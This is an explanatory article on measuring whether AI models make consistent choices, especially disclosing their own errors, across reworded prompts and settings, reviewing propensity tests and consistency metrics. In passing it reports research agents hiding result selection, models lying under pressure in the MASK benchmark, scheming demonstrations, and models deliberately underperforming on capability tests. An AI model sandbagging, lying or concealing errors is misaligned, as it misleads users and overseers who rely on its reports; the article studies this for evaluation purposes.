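# Measuring whether AI models choose the same behaviour when surface details change

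## What a model can do and what it tends to do

Behavioural consistency is the degree to which an AI model makes the same choice when the same decision is presented in different words, tasks or settings. Researchers measure it because developers can test a model in only a small number of situations before release, and users then bring it a vast number of others. If a model admits a mistake in one test, a company that plans to rely on it needs some idea of whether it would also admit a mistake in a different document for a different reader. Most tests of AI models measure capability, which is how well a model performs when conditions favour success. Consistency is instead a question about propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it is able to take several courses of action.

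### Models, prompts and agents

The models are mostly large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text for tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. A prompt is the input that a user or another program gives to the model. The model builds its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers on different runs. Operators can reduce the randomness, but at ordinary settings each answer is only one of those the model might have given.

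Many models now work as agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight. The extra software that gives a model its tools is called scaffolding. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, and it usually produces one number, such as the percentage of correct answers. Deployment means putting a system to work for real users.

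Suppose an AI assistant is preparing the closing report on a building project. Two weeks earlier, it told the project manager that spending was 4% under budget. While filling in the final tables, it finds that it had overlooked an invoice and that spending was actually 2% over. It can say that the earlier figure was wrong and explain why, or it can print the new total without comment and leave the manager to discover the mismatch later. Real agents make similar omissions. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on wrong numbers in the work of AI research agents, describes a case in which agents ran many near-identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. The agents' working notes showed that they were aware of this.

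### What one run can prove

If the assistant discloses the overlooked invoice once, that shows it can. It found the mistake, treated it as a mistake and described it accurately. It could hardly have done this by luck, as it might have picked the right answer to a multiple-choice question. But the run shows almost nothing about how often the assistant tends to disclose. An assistant that discloses in 95 runs out of 100 could have produced it, and so could one that discloses in 5. A single silent run is no more informative, since either assistant could have produced that too.

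If the chance of disclosure on any one run is p, the chance of seeing at least one disclosure in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05 and k = 50, this is about 0.92. A tester who does 50 runs will therefore very probably establish that the assistant can disclose, even though it stays silent 19 times out of 20.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured this gap directly in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They gave a small language model an arithmetic game in which it must combine four numbers into an expression that reaches a target. A program can check every answer, so it is always clear whether the model failed. The researchers started with a version of the model that already reported many of its failures, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated this reinforcement learning stage 20 times, changing only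 the random seed. The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of their failures that they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

Those 20 models would score nearly the same on a test of problem-solving. The reward did not depend on admissions, so that behaviour could drift during training. The main model is tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In a version with 7 billion, admissions still varied a great deal, but so did problem-solving ability, so the contrast between the two is less clear.

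The same experiments show why a model's silence should be interpreted carefully. Feng and colleagues could not tell whether a silent model had failed to recognise its error or had recognised it and not said so. In another puzzle, models rarely made real checks of their answers until the researchers added examples of checking to the training. It therefore matters that the assistant in the building project has *found* the invoice, because a model that never checked would also say nothing about it, without having chosen to conceal anything.

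### Why capability tests look for the best result

One good run is enough to prove that a model has an ability, so capability testers search for one. They rewrite the prompt, allow many attempts, supply tools, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on the task). Researchers call this "elicitation", and they use the same word for searching for conditions that bring out a bad behaviour.

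Without elicitation, a low score may only reflect a bad prompt. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, recall that OpenAI's model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step could raise its performance significantly. Thorough elicitation also matters for safety, because people who want to misuse a model will try hard to draw out its abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of using fine-tuning, optimised prompts and teams of agents in its tests, and scaling its effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind.

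The same method doesn't work for measuring a propensity. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on the assistant, finds that "be scrupulous about earlier mistakes" works best, and reports the disclosure rate under that prompt. The result shows that the assistant can follow an instruction, but a manager who doesn't give that instruction can't use it to predict how often the assistant will disclose its mistakes.

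Shevlane and colleagues gave the distinction an influential form in AI safety. To assess whether a model could cause extreme harm, they proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it has skills such as breaking into computer systems, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it has the propensity to use its skills harmfully. They expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build because these must show that the model will behave well across a wide range of settings. They pointed out that an agent's statement that it does not object to being shut down is no evidence of what it would do if it had a genuine opportunity to prevent the shutdown. They recommended testing in as many settings as possible, focusing on those most likely to reveal a failure, and studying how behaviour carries over from one setting to another.

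The vocabulary has since spread. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define alignment as the propensity to use one's capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

### Tests that offer a real choice

*Dangerous Propensity Evaluations*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, says a propensity test must offer several valid options, all within the model's capabilities, without framing that pushes the model towards one of them. The tester then presents the same underlying choice with different surface details. For example, the tester might replace the building project with a hospital's fundraising drive, and the overlooked invoice with a misread column of donations. In both scenarios, the assistant has made an error in a figure that a reader has relied on, and must choose whether to disclose it. If it discloses the error in one scenario but not the other, a detail that should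 not matter has changed its choice. The chapter also warns that models are so sensitive to framing that a tester can easily end up measuring behaviour that the wording of the test accidentally prompted.

To keep ability from affecting the results, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) wrote deliberately easy questions for *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. Each question had one option that a model biased in one direction would tend to pick, one for a model biased in the other direction, and a third that no strongly biased model should pick.

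They also proposed a mathematical form for propensities. In the usual models of capability, more is always better, so the chance of success only ever rises with ability. Propensities often do not work that way. Offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, a very timid agent takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, and both do worse on average than an agent that takes the middle option. The formula therefore has two edges:

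P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the model's position on a scale, such as risk aversion, and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper edges of the band in which the model tends to succeed on the question. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply the chance of success falls at the edges, and A scales the result so that the chance of success in the middle of the band is 1. If b_u goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for a capability. Disclosure plausibly has a band too, since an assistant that stopped to disclose every rounding difference would also spoil the report.

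Measuring a model's propensities is useful if it improves predictions of what the model will do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. Giving the program measures of the model's propensities as well as its capabilities improved predictions slightly on benchmarks the program had never seen, by 0.019 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. There was no reliable gain on new questions from benchmarks it had already seen.

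*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity, with ten contexts for each. Its quality check shows that the instruments are still rough. One AI model wrote the questions and recorded the intended band for each, and a second model judged the bands without seeing that record. The two models' bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and differed by at most one step at each edge on 83.2%.

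### Capability and propensity as dispositions

These practical questions rest on a philosophical one about what sort of property a tendency is. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions. A disposition is a property that consists in what a thing would do under given conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass safely on a shelf is still fragile, because it would break if struck hard enough. To measure its fragility, one keeps the properties of the glass fixed, varies the force of the blow, and records how the probability of breaking changes.

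For AI systems they write the quantity to measure as

p(v | π, θ)

Here v stands for the behaviour being measured, such as disclosing the error, and π stands for the properties of the situation that influence it. θ stands for the hidden properties of the system, which stay fixed throughout a test. This is broader than the θ in the previous formula, which was one position on one scale. The vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the probability of the behaviour, given that situation and that system. Measuring a system this way produces a curve showing how the probability changes as one feature of the situation varies, or a surface if several features vary at once.

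Capability and propensity share this form but depend on different parts of π. A capability varies with the demands of the task, which for the assistant would include how many invoices it must compare and how many currencies it must convert. A propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the manager has already announced the savings to the board or whether an auditor is going to read the report. These facts change how attractive disclosure is, but they don't make it harder to write.

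Voudouris and colleagues use this account to criticise the two most common kinds of AI test. They illustrate their objection to average scores with a cup of tea. Someone who wants to know the tea's temperature but has no theory of heat dips in eight objects that are to hand, including glass tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and people's hands. Five of the eight react, so the person records the temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the score depends on which objects were available and gives no basis for extending the measurement to hotter or colder drinks. They argue that a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same problems.

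Averages hide just as much about propensities. Suppose two assistants each disclose their errors in 60% of test cases. The first does so 60% of the time whatever the circumstances. The second always discloses when nobody minds, but only 20% of the time when the manager has already boasted of the savings, and the test contains equal numbers of both cases. Despite the identical averages, the second assistant is only a third as likely as the first to disclose an error after the manager has boasted.

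In red-teaming, testers craft prompts until a system misbehaves. Voudouris and colleagues argue that failures provoked this way are also poor evidence of what a system tends to do, because testers sample only a tiny share of possible situations and pick those where failure is likely. The results cannot distinguish a system that misbehaves only under contrived pressure from one that does so readily.

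This seems right as a point about measurement, but it goes somewhat too far as a verdict on the tests. An average over situations that resemble real use, in realistic proportions, is a practical measure of how often the behaviour will happen. A provoked failure proves that the behaviour is possible, which may be all a developer needs to know if the behaviour is catastrophic. The alternative is also unfinished. Its proponents acknowledge that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features of a situation affect an AI system's behaviour. Their own illustration is inconsistent too, because it sets out to measure a propensity for honest answers but then uses a different behaviour as its v, namely whether the system gives out forbidden instructions.

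Demands and incentives can also overlap. A tight deadline leaves the assistant less time to trace the error and also gives it a reason to skip the explanation. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other sensible ways to divide up π.

In their notation, a consistency test checks whether p(v | π, θ) changes with surface details, which are features of the situation that should not affect it under the norm being tested. For example, the assistant should be equally likely to own up whether the budget is in euros or dollars. If the disclosure rate changes with the currency, currency is one of the causes of the behaviour, and the tester has to include it in π whether or not it belongs there.

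### Deception needs both

Some behaviours depend on both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Shevlane and colleagues list deception among the dangerous capabilities, since it takes skill to construct a believable falsehood, predict its effect on a human and keep track of what to withhold. The textbook chapter discusses it as a propensity. Both are reasonable, because a system must both attempt deception and have the skill to succeed. A system that attempts deception in 90% of cases and succeeds in 10% of its attempts deceives people in 9% of cases. So does a system that attempts it in 10% of cases and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. An overseer who counts only successful deceptions cannot tell the two systems apart. But if further training makes the first system as skilled as the second without changing how often it attempts deception, it will deceive people in 81% of cases.

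*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model knows from its tendency to lie. The researchers first establish what a model believes by asking about a fact several times in neutral terms. Separately, they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement about the same fact, such as drafting a press statement. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral ones, they count it as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief on the matter and don't count a lie. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 27% to 63%. Across a wider set, models trained with more computing power were much more accurate about the facts and, if anything, less honest.

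The apparent decline in that last result may partly reflect ability, which the test was designed to exclude. Cases without a stable belief count as "not a lie", which raises the honesty score, so weaker models may score better partly because they know less and have fewer chances to lie.

The best-known demonstrations of AI systems deceiving their overseers are ambiguous in a similar way. *Dangerous Propensity Evaluations* points out that the researchers often told the models to pursue a goal strongly and made information about their training very conspicuous. Such experiments establish that the models can scheme, but not how inclined they are to do so unprompted. Capability measurements also depend on propensities, since every capability score rests on the assumption that the system is trying. In one set of experiments that the textbook describes, two of Anthropic's 2024 models deliberately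 did badly on capability tests when a poor score seemed likely to let them stay helpful in the long term, although nobody had given them a goal.

The assistant with the missing invoice would pass the test that Ren and colleagues built, because the test counts false statements but not withheld true ones. A tester could still adapt their design by asking the assistant, in a separate run with the same files and nothing at stake, whether the figure from two weeks ago was right. If the assistant reliably says it was wrong but leaves this out of its report to the manager, ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission.

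## When two test cases pose the same choice

A tester who compares the building report with the hospital fundraising drive assumes that the assistant faces the same decision in both, though the two cases share almost no wording. If the cases differ in some way that matters to that decision, an assistant that owns up in one and stays silent in the other may have responded sensibly to two different situations.

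Two test cases pose the same choice when the model has the same options in both, the options have the same relevant consequences, and the same norm applies. A norm is a standard for what the model should do. It can come from a developer's written policy, a law, a user's instructions or a moral principle. Suppose the norm is that anyone who finds a material error in a figure they gave someone should tell that person if they still rely on it. The assistant can explain the correction or print the new total without comment. The relevant consequence of silence is that the reader keeps a false belief about money they are responsible for. The options, consequence and norm are the same whether the error came from an overlooked invoice or a misread column of donations.

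The norm determines which consequences are relevant and how to judge a model that changes its answer. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, tested models on 1,730 ethical dilemmas. In one, a woman discovers that her brother has been cheating on his wife, and she can either urge him to confess or keep his secret. They recorded which action a model chose, then posed the dilemma again with a bad outcome attached to that action and a good outcome attached to the other. GPT-4o switched in 5.6% of cases and the much smaller Qwen2-7B in 31.9%.

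Whether GPT-4o did better depends on the moral theory used to judge it. Under deontology, duties hold whatever the outcome, so the added outcomes were irrelevant and GPT-4o was right to mostly disregard them. Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes, so by that standard GPT-4o mostly disregarded the facts that mattered. Yuan and colleagues interpret the low figure as a leaning towards deontology, but a model that made little use of the added text would also produce a low figure.

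### Three classes of detail

A detail is therefore only "surface" relative to a norm, and a tester has to name the norm before sorting the details.

Some details are neutral, meaning that no sensible norm makes them relevant to the choice. Examples include the order of the options and whether they are labelled with letters or numbers. If a model changes its choice when the tester reverses the order, the tester can call this inconsistent without taking a position on ethics.

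Other details, such as whether anyone will check the report, could easily sway a decision, but the norm being tested excludes them as reasons. An assistant that admits its error only when an auditor is coming is responding to an understandable incentive, but it isn't following the norm. Excluded details are often the most useful ones for safety testing because they include the conditions under which a fault would go unnoticed. They are also easier to dispute than neutral details, since a different norm might make them relevant.

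Relevant details are those that should change the answer. For example, if the accounts department has already sent the manager the corrected figure, the assistant has nothing left to disclose. Relevant details need not be moral ones. Which year's budget the invoice belongs to is a bookkeeping fact, but it determines whether there was an error. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Haas and colleagues' road map for testing moral competence, which treats moral judgment as the product of many interacting considerations, including non-moral and morally irrelevant ones.

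Surface details are the neutral and the excluded ones together.

### Variations on the overlooked invoice

If the tester changes only the manager's name and the model makes a different choice, the model is being inconsistent. This is especially worrying if the choice varies with the nationality or gender that the name suggests. The exception is when the new name identifies a different person in the story. For example, if the new name belongs to the colleague who approved the overlooked invoice, the manager may already know about it.

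Dates work the same way. Moving the whole project from March to October should not change the choice the model faces, but moving the original report from two weeks ago to six years ago could, because the project may have since closed and nobody may still be relying on the figure.

The beneficiary is whoever gains from silence about the error. It might be a manager whose bonus depends on staying under budget, a charity that would lose a grant, or the company that built the assistant. Under the disclosure norm, the reader should learn of the error no matter who gains from silence, so a model is inconsistent if its choice changes with the beneficiary. In a test of attitudes to risk, a different beneficiary can justify a different choice, because gambling on another person's behalf may raise separate ethical concerns, as Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*.

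"Stakes" can mean the size of an error or the difficulty of admitting it, and testers need to separate the two. An overlooked €3 invoice on a project worth millions is not material, so silence is acceptable. As the error grows, disclosure should become more likely or stay at the same level. An assistant that reports a 2% overrun and hides a 20% one does the reverse. Admitting the error may also be difficult, for example because the manager has already announced the savings to the board. Under the norm, that difficulty doesn't justify silence, and if anything the announcement makes silence more harmful.

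Changing the audience from an auditor to a file that nobody is expected to check also changes only an excluded detail, as long as someone still relies on the figures. Replacing the manager with a journalist is different because the assistant may have no right to give a journalist the client's budget. Norms of confidentiality and disclosure then compete, so a different choice would not be inconsistent.

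Fictional framing is the hardest case. If the prompt asks for a short story about an assistant that finds an invoice, the options have changed, because the model is choosing whether a character stays silent rather than whether to stay silent itself. If the prompt keeps the whole task and only adds that the company and its accounts are invented, then strictly speaking a relevant consequence has gone, because no real reader will be misled. But tests like this one nearly always use invented companies, and a tester who excuses every difference between invented and real cases can no longer use the tests to predict real conduct. It seems better to treat the framing as an excluded detail, state that decision, and report the framing's effect separately.

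### Three kinds of consistency

Repeat consistency is how often the assistant makes the same choice when the tester reruns an identical prompt. The tester doesn't have to argue that the two cases are equivalent, because nothing has changed, and the result is a baseline for all other comparisons. If the assistant discloses in 60% of runs of a single prompt, two runs of that prompt will disagree 48% of the time. The tester would then learn almost nothing from one disagreement between two differently worded prompts.

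A model has wording consistency if it makes the same choice when the phrasing, option order or answer format changes. It has setting consistency if it makes the same choice when the surrounding task, domain or situation changes, such as from a building site to a hospital or from an audited report to an unaudited one. Claims about setting consistency need the most support, because a larger change makes it more likely that the tester has overlooked a relevant difference.

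Researchers have not settled on how to use the terms "consistency" and "robustness". Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reserve "consistency" for repeated identical runs. They use "robustness" for performance under paraphrased instructions, harmless changes to the software environment such as reordered data fields, and tool failures. They also measure whether an agent succeeds at a task rather than what it chooses. Their score for paraphrased prompts is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1, so an agent that solved half of the tasks before the change and only the other half after it would get a perfect score. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* uses "robustness" for verdicts on dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes, which have no agreed correct answer.

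"Sensitivity" is a more confusing term, because it can name a fault or a virtue. Yuan and colleagues use it to mean that a model's answers depend on how the prompt presents a dilemma. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, use it to mean the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a case.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) uses "verdict stability" for steadiness across paraphrases and "decisiveness" for a rate of choosing an action that is close to 0% or 100%. Decisiveness resembles repeat consistency, but the paper calculates it after averaging over five paraphrases. A model that always acts under three of the wordings and never under the other two would score 0.04 out of 1 for decisiveness, even though it makes the same choice every time it sees the same prompt.

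| Work | Repeat consistency | Wording consistency | Setting consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | "outcome consistency" (of success) | "prompt robustness" (of success) | no separate term |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | "sampling stability" | "perturbation stability" | "consistency" |
| Yuan and colleagues | no separate term | low "sensitivity" | "consistency" |
| Libert and colleagues | "decisiveness", roughly | "verdict stability" | no separate term |

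### When the answer ought to change

Two experiments tested changes at the boundary between surface and substance. The more recent, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), added context to dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One variant adds that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family". The options are always to kill the leader or to refuse. To average out neutral details, the researchers asked about each version in three formats and both option orders, ten times each.

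Across 22 models, most of the average shifts were towards breaking the rule, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each, and people shifted in the same direction. Added consequences moved them by 8.3 points, emotional detail by 10.5 and a personal relationship by 12.2. The researchers had deliberately chosen kinds of context that psychologists already knew to affect human judgment, so the models' shifts don't necessarily show inconsistency.

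A shift in human answers shows that a detail matters to people, but not that it should. The participants were mostly young Europeans who were told to go with their gut feeling. The fact that the hostages are family is relevant under a norm that recognises special duties to relatives, but excluded under a norm of strict impartiality. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much sensitivity to context is desirable.

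Their design has two weaknesses as a test of consistency. They intended the variants to keep the underlying consequences fixed, but the gang's further crimes are a consequence that the original hostage dilemma does not mention. They also acknowledge that they ran no controls with morally irrelevant changes, such as an extra sentence about the weather. Those changes might have altered some models' choices too, so it is hard to tell how much of each shift came from the content of the added context.

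A model that agrees with people on the original dilemmas also won't necessarily shift its answers as people do when the context changes. GPT-4o-mini matched the human verdict on 13 of the 20 dilemmas, the most of any model. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched on only 7, yet its shifts followed the human ones more closely than GPT-4o-mini's did for two of the three kinds of context. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports a related gap for whistleblowing, where its five models broadly reproduced some of the human results but portrayed disclosure as more public-spirited and less hostile than people did.

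The opposite fault is too little sensitivity. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier studies and altered a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the altered set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models. On the original descriptions, the models' ratings were almost perfectly correlated with the human ones. The altered descriptions separated them:

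| Change in the description | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
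| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The average change was 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments. The correlation between original and altered ratings was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, so GPT-4o-mini ranked the altered descriptions almost exactly as it had ranked the originals.

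All four models are old, so these figures may not describe current ones. The human ratings are also an imperfect guide, because some of the altered sentences are absurd, people disagreed widely about many of them, and an average near zero can hide that disagreement. But it's clear without a survey that "wrongfully" and "rightfully" are opposites. If a tester had mistaken these alterations for harmless rewordings, GPT-4o-mini would have scored almost perfectly on wording consistency because it failed to respond to the changes.

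### Safeguards

Kilov and colleagues make the same point about their own method, since a model that gave the same generic answer every time would look perfectly steady while showing no sensitivity. A good test therefore needs some changes that should alter the answer and some that shouldn't, and the tester should write down which are which before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester can too easily explain a surprising shift afterwards as a sensible response to context.

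Libert and colleagues built such a prediction into their design. In one of their scenarios, a technical-support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises over five levels from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. As the price rises, the rate of recommending may stay flat, rise steadily or fall steadily, but it should not change direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, which counts in its favour. GPT-5.4 recommended it less and less up to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth, which counts against it. The rule could be stricter, since an agent that recommended the upgrade more often as the price rose would also pass.

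Changes meant to be neutral need checking too, preferably by people who haven't seen the models' answers. When Kilov and colleagues added supposedly irrelevant details to moral cases, they had two experts judge whether the details were irrelevant. After 30 cases the experts agreed almost completely, but the full set had 1,000 cases, and for that the researchers relied on an automatic score based on moral vocabulary. Such a score could easily miss a change like the one from "shame" to "shave".

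They also checked whether their measure could detect a failure. They had eight models list the morally relevant features of each case, with and without distracting material, and scored how similar the two lists were in meaning. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists drawn from unrelated cases. A far weaker model scored at or near the score for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect instability. But two lists can be more similar than lists from unrelated cases and still differ on something important. A stricter comparison would use the similarity between repeated lists for the *same* unchanged case.

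Control cases, in which the right answer is clear and differs from the model's usual one, provide another check. Libert and colleagues had an agent at a financial company handle a customer's question about data policy. The company prefers the agent to link to the online policy, while the customer wants a direct answer, so either choice is defensible. In one set of controls, the legal team reports errors in the agent's internal documents and the customer is happy to read the policy online, so the agent should give the link. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had answered directly nearly every time in the original version, sometimes still did so here, and it chose correctly in only about seven in ten of the scenario's control cases. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in all of them, although its choices in the original version were erratic.

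For the invoice, a tester could add a case in which the manager already has the corrected figure and another in which the manager asks directly whether any earlier numbers were wrong. An assistant that repeats its explanation when the manager already has the corrected figure is probably disclosing out of habit, whatever its score on other cases. Controls also rest on assumptions. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that theirs depend on contestable judgments about who has legitimate authority and what the people involved agree on.

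### The objection that no two prompts are equivalent

A sceptic could reply that this sorting has no real basis, because any change to a prompt changes the information in it. A formal tone suggests a formal workplace. A name suggests a country, and countries differ in how bluntly colleagues correct one another. Even option order might be informative, if people tend to list the option they favour first. On this view, a model that changes its answer is responding to a real difference that the tester has decided not to count.

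A language model's answer depends on the exact text it receives, so there may be no underlying decision that stays the same across two wordings. Libert and colleagues say their results fit either a stable policy that surface features obscure or no such policy at all.

To pose the same choice, two test cases need to match only on what the norm makes relevant, so their prompts can differ. If a model fails to tell a manager about an invoice in both cases, the manager is equally misinformed in each. People rely on this kind of sameness all the time. Court cases always differ in some respects, but a judge could not justify a harsher sentence by pointing out that the file was in a different-coloured folder. Whether the model has an underlying policy is a separate question about what causes its behaviour.

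Testers can also state their assumptions. Mikaelson and colleagues define stability relative to a "reference class", a published list of variations that should not affect a genuine risk preference. One variation adds that a financial adviser will review the answer. A critic might argue that this gives a model a legitimate reason to be more cautious, and could then exclude that variation and keep the rest.

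The size of an effect also matters. A slight hint in the phrasing might justify a slight shift, but Libert and colleagues found that paraphrases at a single level of stakes could change how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points. It is hard to believe that a paraphrase that keeps every number and morally relevant fact contains a hint strong enough to justify so large a shift.

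The objection is stronger when the whole setting changes. Someone might argue that a hospital owes its donors more candour than a builder owes a project manager, because donors give their money on trust and cannot inspect the accounts. If the norm includes that distinction, an assistant that discloses more often in the fundraising case is applying the norm correctly. A tester who calls this inconsistent has to explain why the donors' position should not matter.

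## How consistency is calculated

After deciding which test cases pose the same choice, the tester runs the assistant several times in each setting, recording 1 when it discloses the overlooked invoice and 0 when it stays silent. Every consistency score summarises the resulting table of ones and zeros. But the scores use different information from the table, so two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

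### From single choices to a score

Here are some invented results for four settings with five runs each:

| Setting | Choices in five runs | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Building project | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1.0 |
| Hospital fundraising drive | 1 1 0 1 1 | 0.8 |
| University payroll | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1.0 |
| Charity grant report | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0.2 |

The disclosure rate in a setting, written p, is the number of disclosures divided by the number of runs. The four rates average 0.75, which doesn't show that the rate was much lower for the grant report. A tester can also report the standard deviation of the rates (0.33 here) and the rate in the worst setting (0.2).

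To calculate the flip rate, the tester pairs each run in one setting with a run in another and counts how often the two choices differ. If the tester pairs the runs in order, the choices differ between the building project and the hospital in one pair out of five, and between the building project and the grant report in four out of five.

Any flip rate includes the repeat baseline, which is the variation between runs of the same prompt. If a model chooses a behaviour at rate p, two runs of the same prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% when p is 0.8. Two runs from settings with rates p and q differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average repeat flip rate of the two settings leaves (p − q)². The hospital and the grant report have rates of 0.8 and 0.2, so the flip rate between them is 68%, of which 32 points are run-to-run variation and 36 come from the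 change of setting.

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average disclosure rate. If a new wording turns disclosure into silence in 10% of pairs and silence into disclosure in another 10%, the average stays the same even though a fifth of the choices have changed. When several details vary at once, researchers often use logistic regression. It gives an odds ratio for each detail, which is the factor by which that detail multiplies the odds of disclosure.

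When there are few runs, the spread and the worst setting both look bad by chance. If an assistant discloses 80% of the time in every setting and is tested five times in each of ten settings, there is a 95% chance that at least one setting will have three disclosures or fewer. The worst setting will then have a measured rate of 60% or lower, even though the true rate is 80% in all ten. A tester who finds a bad setting should run it again and use only the new runs to estimate its rate.

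To measure repeat consistency, Rabanser and colleagues use a formula based on variance. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The overall score is the average of the task scores. A task scores 0 if the model is equally likely to make either choice, 0.36 if it makes one choice 80% of the time, and 1 if it always makes the same choice. The score equals 1 minus twice the repeat flip rate. In the invented table, the four settings score 1, 0.36, 1 and 0.36. The formula measures how often the model repeats a choice, regardless of which choice it is, so the hospital and the grant report count as equally consistent.

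Rabanser and colleagues apply the formula to success and failure, with five runs per task, but it works for any choice between two options. With so few runs, the score is too high on average. A task with a true rate of 0.5 should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the expected score is 0.2. At a true rate of 0.8, the expected score is 0.49 instead of 0.36. A tester can remove this bias by finding the share of the ten possible pairs of runs that disagree and subtracting twice that share from 1.

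### At least once, or every time

If p is the chance of disclosure in a single run, the chance of at least one disclosure in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of disclosure in every run is p^k. In tests of agents, these quantities are called pass@k and pass^k. The gap between them widens quickly as k grows. At p = 0.8 and k = 5, pass@k is over 99.9% and pass^k is 33%.

Since p is unknown, the tester has to estimate both p and p^k from n runs with c disclosures. The obvious estimate of p^k is (c/n)^k, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this is too high on average. It is equivalent to drawing k runs from the record when the same run can be drawn more than once, and a repeated run is not a new success. The unbiased estimate is the share of all groups of k different runs that contain only disclosures,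 or C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from n. With 16 disclosures in 20 runs and k = 5, the obvious method gives 0.33 and the unbiased one 0.28. With either method, the tester must calculate the estimate for each setting before averaging, because putting the average rate into the formula generally gives a different answer.

AI agents complete many more tasks at least once than they complete on every attempt. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether the right records, and only those, had changed. The open model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts. It completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% of them all 20 times. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that scores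 fall by a factor of two to three when agents must succeed in all three tries rather than at least one. Much published work doesn't include the results needed to see this gap. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the average success rate, too often from a single run, and seldom say how many runs there were.

### Two models with the same average

Models A and B both disclose the error 80% of the time on average across ten settings. Model A discloses it 80% of the time in each setting, while Model B always discloses it in eight settings and never in the other two.

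| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average disclosure rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of the ten rates | 0 | 0.40 |
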